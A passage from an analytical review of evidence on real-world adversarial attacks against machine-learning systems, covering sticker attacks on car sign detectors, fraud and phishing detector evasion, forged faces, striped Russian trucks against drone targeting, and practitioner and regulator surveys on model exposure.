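As in the earlier stop-sign example, real frames aren't independent. If an attack works in either all 20 frames or none, a 90% success rate per frame is also a 90% success rate per pass, so the true figure for hiding would be between 12% and 90%.

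The number of chances the car has to detect the sign is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate it as *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance over which the car can recognise the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the shortest time it needs to store the sign. Their experiment showed that one second is enough but did not test shorter times. For a car at 30 miles an hour that can recognise a sign from 30 metres, *t* = 1 second gives about two chances, and an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign in 79% of passes. With *t* = 0.05 seconds, the car gets about 45 chances and the attack almost always fails.

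The researchers recalculated results for research models by averaging over this whole range of times. With full knowledge of the model, the three hiding attacks worked in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames, but their estimated success rates against a car with memory were 7%, 45% and 5%. For one of these methods, the researchers also estimated the success rate of a false sign at 88% with full knowledge and 64% on average against unfamiliar models. They did not test false signs on the four cars, so we don't know whether false signs would fool them as easily.

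Memory may not explain the car results as well as Wang and colleagues suggest. Every attack on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory. Car 2 had it and was the only car that any attack fooled. Hiding a sign from a car with memory works only if the detector misses the sign during the whole approach, so the successful stickers were very effective against Car 2's detector. The simplest explanation is that most of the stickers didn't transfer to the cars' detectors, though memory could also have prevented some partial successes.

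A manufacturer could make false signs less effective by requiring the car to recognize a sign several times before storing it, but this would make real signs easier to hide. Suppose the car in the 20-frame example needs five recognitions instead of one. A false sign that works in 10% of frames would then succeed in 4% of passes, down from 88%, but an attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames would succeed in 96%, up from 12%. The better choice depends on which error is more dangerous for that type of sign, and on whether the car can check the sign against a map.

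### Why the success rates can't be ranked

| Target | Attacker's knowledge | Attempts | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production fraud detector | Training data | 44 transactions | Automatic acceptance | 13.6% |
| Self-built drone, progressive patterns | Full knowledge of the tracker | 7 for each of 2 trackers | Drone carried to within 0.5 m | 100% |
| Commercial drones | No inside knowledge | 10 flights per drone | Drone within 9, 6 or 0.5 m | 0% to 80% |
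| Commercial cars | No inside knowledge | 90 runs | Car did not display the sign | 6.7% |

The two studies counted failures differently, which may make the commercial drones look much easier to fool than the cars. Xie and colleagues report the success rate of the one umbrella that worked. If they had averaged over four patterns, three of which always failed, the HoverAir X1's collision rate would have been 20% instead of 80%. Wang and colleagues averaged over every combination they tried, including the best sticker on the most vulnerable function, which had a 100% success rate.

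The best result is the more relevant figure if the attacker can practise on a copy of the target and keep only the pattern that works. An attacker who meets an unfamiliar drone, or who puts a sticker on a sign that many different cars will pass, can expect a result closer to the average.

People could still prevent harm after many of these attacks succeeded. A driver can see a stop sign that the car fails to display, and a drone's operator can take over the controls. Neither UC Irvine study measured how often drivers or operators would react in time. In the Sony test, the accepted frauds had already bypassed the human check, and anyone who noticed them later would have to recover the money instead of stopping the payment.

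## Recorded attacks by fraudsters and armed forces

Criminals and armies have no reason to compute an attack against a model if a simpler trick works. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use such tricks. Their evidence comes from three cases in industry: Facebook's defences against spam, a commercial detector of phishing pages, and a public contest in evading such detectors. None concerns payments, but phishing is a form of fraud, and Facebook's layers of control resemble a bank's.

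### Spam, phishing and a contest

Facebook's software first looks for signs that a script or bot is acting instead of a person. It then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves unlike ordinary accounts, for instance by acting too fast. A model classifies the text or picture only after these checks, although most research papers attack this step. A spammer usually can't tell which check blocked him, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The result of one check can also affect another, so an account that looks slightly fake may face a lower limit on how much it can post.

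This arrangement makes black-box attacks difficult because they often need a long series of automatic queries, which the first layer is meant to detect. However, the case study describes the defences without counting attacks, so it doesn't show how often spammers try sophisticated ones.

The phishing study examines real attacks, in which web pages imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. The detector combined several image classifiers and sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, of which 9,174 were uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of 4,600 of these and found the 100 possible adversarial examples mentioned earlier, about 2% of the pages they reviewed.

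The most common tactics were changing how the company's name looked (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The company's name was missing from 16 pages and its logo from 13, and six of these pages had neither. The researchers counted 147 uses of such tactics on the 100 pages, which means that many pages combined several. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

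These 100 pages partly evaded the detector, which was uncertain enough about them to need a human decision. The sample excludes every page that the detector passed with high confidence, and the most successful attacks would be among those. The study also doesn't report how many people the pages deceived.

The researchers discarded pages that looked very different from the training data, such as those with a company's new logo. Discarding them made sense for phishing, because a company can change its logo for ordinary reasons. But an attacker can also make something look unfamiliar on purpose, which is how experts on the war in Ukraine explain the striped paint on Russian trucks.

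In the 2021 contest, skilled contestants could query seven phishing detectors freely and see the exact phishing probability after every query. They received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code without changing how the pages looked. A page evaded a detector if its phishing probability fell below 10%. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, fewer than five for each combination of page and detector. They had planned to copy the detectors with a surrogate model, but dropped the idea because it takes many queries and the leader at that point had used only a few hundred. They relied instead on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth-placed team, which probably automated its attack, used 9,982 queries.

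Apruzzese and colleagues warn that query counts don't reflect the time and expertise an attack takes. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12, whereas the winners made their last submission on day 42. The winners were deliberately waiting to see how others did, so the difference in days overstates the difference in effort, but their attack was still far from simple. The contest is better evidence that expertise can replace optimisation than that anyone could do this easily. A payment fraudster making 320 queries would also have to make 320 payments on stolen cards.

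### Whether an optimised attack would look different

Apruzzese and colleagues concede much of the objection that nobody would recognise a well-made optimised attack. They write that it is extremely difficult to prove how an attacker arrived at a given page, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker, although forensic methods might eventually help.

The counts show what attackers changed, but not how they chose the changes. A phisher who blurred a logo, for example, may have guessed that blurring would help, or may have tried a hundred degrees of blur on a surrogate model and kept the one with the lowest score. The finished page could look the same either way.

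An attack is even harder to recognise in a payment record than in a picture. A transfer of 417 euros may be an honest purchase, a thief's guess or the output of an attack program. A bank is more likely to notice the earlier search for a payment that would pass, such as a series of payments that differ in one field at a time. A fraudster with a good surrogate model of the bank's detector would run that search on his own computer, where the bank can't see it.

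Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. These counts are low, but a keyword search finds only incidents that somebody recognised, reported and described in those terms.

The paper's economic argument doesn't depend on recognising optimised attacks. It quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that computing an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. He also asks why a defender should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already get through. This explains why criminals may not bother with optimisation now, but it applies only as long as simpler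 attacks keep working.

### Tested cards and forged faces

Criminals with many stolen card numbers commonly make small purchases to find out which cards still work. This trial and error needn't involve evading a learned model, since a refusal may come from the card's status, a spending limit or a hand-written rule. The criminals don't need to know why a card was refused, because they can try the next one.

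Attacks on identity checks leave clearer evidence, because investigators can later establish that the person whose face appeared was never there. In 2021, Chinese media reported that prosecutors in Shanghai had charged two people over false tax invoices. The pair had passed a government face-recognition check using moving images made from photographs of other people. The invoices had a total face value of about 500 million yuan (roughly 76 million dollars), though this was not the pair's profit.

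A learned system failed in that case, but the reports describe forged video, not the kind of pattern computed against a model that most research on adversarial examples studies. The check had to match a face to an identity and confirm that a live person was in front of the camera. The images showed the right face, so the match was correct, but the system accepted a forgery as live.

Hong Kong police described similar frauds in February 2024. Criminals had used eight stolen identity cards in 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and forged faces had fooled face-recognition software at least 20 times. Without the number of failed attempts, these figures don't give a success rate. The police also described a finance employee who had paid out about 200 million Hong Kong dollars after a video call with forgeries of his colleagues. In that case the fraudsters deceived a person,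 and any model that checked the transfers would have been checking payments made by an authorised employee.

None of these cases shows a thief using a surrogate model to design payments that get past a transaction-scoring model, which is the attack the offline bank experiments simulate.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted with bold stripes began to appear on social media. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Ukraine was then stepping up its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article on Vesti.bg that draws on The Telegraph, such medium-range strikes increased fourfold between February and May. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

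One of the drones involved is the US-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $4,600 to $6,000. Its software may flag possible targets. The operator selects one, and the drone completes the attack by itself.

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of truck in the photographs, Ural and KAMAZ, and two paint patterns. One pattern has fairly straight zebra stripes and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most of the outside of each truck, including the wheels and tyres. It's unclear whether the painters used black as well as white or left the usual dark green showing between the stripes. It's also unclear from the photographs how many trucks have this paint.

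The explanation that the stripes are meant to confuse drones comes partly from pro-Russian bloggers, quoted alongside Western researchers in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. The paint resembles the dazzle camouflage that British warships first used in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading when aiming a torpedo. A drone that can correct its course until impact needs such estimates less, so the stripes would mainly have to stop software from recognising the trucks.

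Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that recognition software learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with the labels on its training pictures. He expects a detector to perform worse on striped trucks if those pictures include none. Developers can't simply make the software more flexible, because a system trained to find military buses shouldn't start selecting school buses. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin calls the striped trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from.

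Painting broad stripes over a whole vehicle counts as evasion, but it requires much less of the attacker than an adversarial patch does. The painters only have to guess that the training pictures show green trucks. They don't have to know the model's parameters, train a surrogate or compute a pattern. The stripes should also stay visible from heights at which the printed patches in outdoor trials shrank to a few pixels.

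### Which part of the attack the paint could disrupt

Newdick assumes that the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches for targets by itself. A Russian blogger instead describes it as a way to confuse the Hornet's guidance in the final phase of flight. The difference matters because finding a truck and following one are separate tasks. If the drone follows its target by template matching, as the consumer drones described earlier do, the reference picture of a striped truck will include the stripes. The tracker can then follow the truck without recognising it as one, and the bold pattern might even make this easier. The Hornet's tracking method isn't public, so this is only a possibility, but it favours Newdick's account.

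The paint might also make software misjudge a vehicle's type without hiding the vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests this problem on seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or camouflage that also works outside visible light. The vehicles generally remained easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The study used mostly close-up, ground-level pictures and did not include stripes, so its results wouldn't apply directly to drones attacking trucks. A drone attacking supply traffic also may not need to tell a Ural truck from a KAMAZ.

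Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, points out in the France 24 article that stripes also don't hide the heat from engines and bodies, which thermal cameras detect. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, says the stripes' effect also depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

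The paint does little to fool people. Humphreys says that a human can easily see through the disguise, and Newdick notes that striped trucks are far more conspicuous than green ones. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators. If an operator is already watching the road, the stripes make the truck easier to spot. They could help more if one operator supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags, because the operator would never see a truck that the software missed.

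### Does the paint work?

Neither side has published measurements of the paint's effect. Ukrainian commander Mykola Kolesnyk said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes at all, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a Ukrainian officer would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. A Russian blogger also thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern software, but added that only combat would show whether they did. His doubts carry a little more weight because they go against his own side's interest.

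Video of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint doesn't always work. Estimating its effect would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads and how many of each were hit. If a tenth of the trucks were striped and the paint made no difference, about 13 of 130 strikes located in a month should have hit striped trucks. If the paint halved their risk, the expected number would be about 7. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so even a month of complete records might not show whether the paint works. Outside observers also don't know what share of the trucks is striped.

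Any benefit would probably be short-lived. Humphreys expects that developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and restart the cycle. The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and "we are continuously adapting too", but he declined to discuss specifics. The swirling pattern may be an early sign of this cycle, although two patterns in a few days could also mean that different units chose their own designs.

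The benefit of painting the trucks depends on which side adapts faster. For example, a pattern might work until the drones' software is updated, and repainting the trucks might then take ten days. The paint would work for 30 days out of every 40 if each update took 30 days, but for only five days out of every 15 if each update took five.

Newdick suggests that drones could learn to search for the old striped pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. A striped truck would then be easier to find than a green one. Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on any one pattern might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar-looking logo.

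### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested the tyres might confuse missiles that find their targets by matching images, but said the tactic's effectiveness was unknown. Others thought the tyres gave some physical protection against drones.

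A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark supports the claim that such a disguise can confuse vision models, but she gave no error rate and did not say that a missile or drone had missed a bomber because of the tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, which is a broader claim than her words support.

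It's also unclear whether the tyres faced a learned model. A missile can compare its camera image with stored pictures without having been trained on examples. Tyres might defeat this older kind of image matching too, but that wouldn't be evidence about neural networks. Moore was speaking about computer vision in general.

Her main concern was how quickly an army can respond. She wanted soldiers who notice a new disguise to be able to label pictures of it and have the model retrained. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Developers would then spend a lot of time on computer vision for very little gain. A pile of tyres can therefore be worthwhile even if it works only briefly, provided that adapting to it takes the other side more effort than it takes to move the tyres.

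Russia also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at its bases, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. Unlike covering a bomber with tyres, this works only if the software recognises an aircraft where there is none. The War Zone reports no measured effect for the outlines either.

### Attacks that never enter the record

In all these cases, the evidence depends on someone noticing the attack and being willing to report it. If a drone fails to recognise a truck, there is no strike and no video, so outsiders may never learn that the paint worked. Both armies also have good reason to keep their own test results secret, since Ukraine would not want to reveal which patterns defeat its drones, nor Russia which ones failed.

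Payment fraud differs in that the money is missing afterwards and many victims complain, but the reason the payment got through usually stays hidden. In the hypothetical bank used at the start, the detector missed 20 of 500 frauds without any attack. If a fraudster deliberately caused a twenty-first miss, the bank would see only one more missed fraud. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) argues that the opacity of AI systems can conceal whether a wrong output came from an honest fault or from manipulation. Outside auditors often see only a system's inputs and outputs, which makes intent even harder to establish.

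Even a bank that identified such an attack might keep it quiet to avoid embarrassment or imitators. Cartella and colleagues withheld the name of the production system they tested for security reasons, even though the test was a friendly one.

The missing cases can distort the record of which methods attackers use. Suppose 950 of 1,000 attacks use simple tricks and 50 use optimisation. If defenders recognise 90% of the simple attacks and 10% of the optimised ones, they will record 855 simple attacks and five optimised ones. Optimised attacks would then make up 0.6% of the record, but 5% of all attempts and about a third of the attacks that nobody recognised. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows that a more serious problem could be hidden behind a record of mostly simple attacks, but it is not evidence that the problem exists.

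Publicity can also make a tactic seem more important than it is. News outlets published striking photographs of zebra-striped trucks and tyre-covered bombers long before anyone could have measured whether the stripes or tyres worked. Ordinary camouflage nets attract much less attention, even if they protect trucks better.

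## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Companies that would not announce an attack may still let their engineers answer an anonymous questionnaire, so surveys could reveal some of the incidents missing from the public record. Surveys can also show how much access outsiders have to the models companies use, something that attack experiments have to assume.

### Twenty-four incidents, five of them attacks on models

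*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. The researchers recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for adversarial attacks and defences. They did not pay the respondents, 35 of whom were academics with no industry experience.

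Twenty-four people (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI-based product or workflow. But six of them described data breaches, four described other ordinary security incidents such as botnets, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. The other five described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning.

In one of the three evasion reports, users had spammed a system to improve their job search. In the other two, image-recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two, only three of the 139 respondents (2.2%) reported an attack.

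One of the two poisoning reports gave few details. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Han and colleagues assumed an attacker with the same kind of access for their lane-detection backdoor, but the employees made the models worse in general and did not need a trigger.

Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a respondent described users who tested different comments against abuse and spam filters and told each other what got through. This is black-box evasion by trial and error, and sharing the results reduces the number of attempts each user needs.

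### Why many respondents weren't worried

About half of the respondents thought an attack on their models within the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. The researchers then described individual attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked respondents to explain why each was relevant or irrelevant to their work. These were the main reasons for calling an attack irrelevant (a reply could contain more than one):

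| Reason | Poisoning (51 replies) | Evasion (49 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could not get at the data | 14 | 11 |
| The attack did not fit the use case | 9 | 10 |
| Nobody would be motivated to try | 8 | 7 |
| A defence was in place | 5 | 4 |
| A person checked the data | 5 | – |
| The attack was too hard | 3 | 3 |

Some of these reasons are convincing for these systems. One company trained its model on clinical studies that it ran itself. Another processed podcast audio stored with several distributors, so an attacker would have had to corrupt copies at more than one.

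The same reasons mostly don't apply to fraud detectors and drones, because their attackers have an obvious motive and control part of the input. The argument that attackers lack access is stronger for poisoning, since outsiders can't edit a bank's training data directly.

Five replies about evasion referred to training data, so these respondents seem to have rejected a different attack from the one described. Six others considered evasion relevant but not a security issue, for instance because they attributed the errors to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

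### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked a second sample of 271 practitioners what a third party could access in one AI project of their choice. Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and open in 6.6%. Model parameters were closed in 75.5% and open in 7.7%. Outsiders could submit inputs to 39.5% of the models and see the outputs of 49.1%.

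The researchers compared these answers with the requirements of six attacks: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model stealing (copying a model using its outputs), membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) and attribute inference (learning a general property of that data).

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to access | Respondents whose project allowed it |
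|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Inputs and model parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion, model stealing, membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 35% to 37% |
| Attribute inference | Model parameters | 4.8% |

All six attacks are therefore applicable, in the sense that some real projects give outsiders the kind of access each one needs. Grosse and colleagues nevertheless call research "often too generous with the attacker" because published attacks tend to assume more access than most projects allow. The number of queries is the clearest example:

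| Queries an outsider can make | Respondents | Published black-box evasion attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few projects set their limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could reach about 24% of the models. Reducing the requirement to 100 would add only five percentage points, and reducing it to a handful could add about 15 more. The top row may also include some exposed models, because the lowest answer on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10", with no option for none. Ten attempts are too few to train a surrogate by querying the target, but a thief with one stolen login might need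 only one attempt.

Poisoning researchers also tend to assume that an attacker can alter a large share of the training data. Of 17 poisoning papers in the comparison, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the data and three altered more. But 30.3% of respondents took no training data from public sources, and 20.4% took less than a tenth of it from them. Fewer than 11% were in the 10% to 30% range that most of the papers study. This criticism applies to Liao and colleagues' lane-detection attack, but not to Han and colleagues', which needed far fewer poisoned images.

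However, whether a bank uses public training data is a poor guide to its exposure. A bank could truthfully answer that its training data is closed and none of it comes from the internet, yet still train on a thief's payments, as in the simulation by Paladini and colleagues. The question about queries is also ambiguous for banks, because an engineer might not count payments as queries.

For vehicles, the survey may understate white-box access because respondents reported what they knew to be accessible, which could leave out models that a buyer can reverse-engineer. Attackers could also work through suppliers. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) adapted pretrained models from third parties, and those models could already contain a backdoor.

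### Why few practitioners defend their models

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, who were recruited on a freelancing platform and paid $89 each. They didn't mention security when recruiting, so that interest in it wouldn't affect who volunteered. Nearly half the interviewees had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it.

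Hardly any of the practitioners had been asked to protect against adversarial attacks. Clients and managers set requirements for accuracy and delivery dates, and compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. The exception was a data scientist working for a defence intelligence agency, who said of these attacks, "we see it all the time". Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

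It was also unclear who was responsible for protecting models. Several interviewees assumed that the security team would do it, but many had little contact with that team. A data scientist at a bank thought the bank's general security measures were sufficient, but those measures don't stop authorised clients from extracting information by querying its models. Another interviewee's company offered models through a public interface, yet he believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples. Engineers with the same misconception could have underreported attackers' access to their models in the survey of 271 practitioners.

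Interviewees who were willing to act found research papers hard to turn into working software and didn't know of any ready-made tools. Experts were expensive, deadlines were short, and some interviewees would not accept any loss of accuracy. One who worked on government finance said that banks would lose money if their models became less accurate. Melo and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy in fraud detectors hardened by adversarial training.

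Mink and colleagues treat these findings as barriers to necessary protection. But going without a defence may be reasonable for some systems, because many survey respondents had good reason to think that nobody could or would attack their models. The interviews also can't show how common each barrier is, because the sample was small and drawn from freelancers. No interviewee reported working on fraud detection or on perception for drones or cars, although one classified aerial images and another didn't disclose their field.

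### What financial regulators have asked

Regulators can survey banks that would ignore a researcher. In the summer of 2024, Luxembourg's financial regulator (CSSF) and central bank (BCL) surveyed institutions about AI and received 461 responses, a response rate of 86% (*Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Among institutions using AI or planning to try it within a year, 54% had security measures for vulnerabilities specific to AI. The figure for banks, payment institutions and e-money institutions was 66%, compared with about 50% in the previous survey, from the winter of 2021–22 (BCL and CSSF, *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

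These figures are much higher than the one in 21 interviewees who had implemented a defence, but the questions differ. The Luxembourg figure covers any AI-specific security measure, and 61% of the reported uses involved generative AI, so a measure could concern a chatbot. Fraud detection and anti-money-laundering remained the most common use at payment and e-money institutions but had fallen from first to fifth at banks. The survey therefore doesn't show that two thirds of fraud detectors are protected against evasion. Over half of the institutions using or planning to try AI also relied on a data science team elsewhere in their corporate group, so the institution that responded may not have built the model.

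The UK has a similar series. Its latest published edition is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, 75% of the 118 firms used AI, and nearly half of those users said they only partly understood the technology they had deployed. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that third parties supplied a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. A bank that buys its fraud detector may not know how the supplier tested it. The regulators planned another edition for 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

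More recent figures mainly show how quickly AI has spread and how much it worries the industry. ECB Banking Supervision said in February 2026 that more than 85% of the large banks it supervises use AI. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) includes fraud detection among the uses that grew strongly between 2023 and 2024. In early 2026, 57 firms answered the Bank of England's survey of financial risks (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE Systemic Risk Survey results H1 2026*, 2026). Significantly more firms than before named AI as the risk hardest to manage and most likely to happen (Davidson, *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*, 2026). Those answers cover AI risk of every kind, so they can't measure concern about attacks on fraud detectors.

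### Who answered, and what they could have noticed

Neither survey by Grosse and colleagues has enough respondents from finance to support separate conclusions. Finance and insurance account for about seven respondents in the first and 13 in the second, and neither paper reports their answers separately. Even if none of the seven had seen an attack, the share of all finance and insurance practitioners who had seen one could be as high as 35%, assuming a random sample. The second survey had about 25 respondents from the automotive industry but does not report their answers separately either, and its list of industries had no entry for drones or robotics.

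The samples weren't random either, since people chose whether to reply. Nine people looked at the first questionnaire and declined because they lacked the knowledge or exposure or thought the topic irrelevant to them. Their absence would make attacks look more common than they are. A tenth person declined for confidentiality reasons, which could have the opposite effect if attacked companies are the most secretive. The second paper gives a margin of error of about 6%, but this covers only chance variation in a random sample, not differences between people who replied and people who didn't. The Luxembourg survey is much stronger on this point because of its response rate, and the CSSF's *Second thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as representative of the country's financial sector.

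The word "attack" leads to both over-reporting and under-reporting. Most of the 24 people who reported a circumvention described something else or gave too little detail. But a bank employee who watches thieves adjust their payments until the payments go through may call this fraud and answer no when asked about attacks.

Respondents also can't report attacks they never noticed. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. In the survey of 271 people, the researchers asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100, but could not use the answers because they clustered so evenly around 50. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that few attacks occurred.

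In the first survey, the 40 respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning rated the attacks as significantly more relevant than the other 99 did, but had not encountered significantly more incidents. Grosse and colleagues note that knowledge may increase concern, or worried people may read more about the subject. They also included an invented threat, training data that deletes the finished model. Some respondents rated it as highly relevant, though it scored well below the real attacks.

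Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, also found that people with a security background were more concerned, but they surveyed only 12 professionals. They ran six statistical tests, and only the result for one measure of privacy background would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. In the survey of 271, knowledge of AI security had no significant relationship with how much access outsiders had to a project, so an expert's concern is a poor measure of how exposed their own system is.
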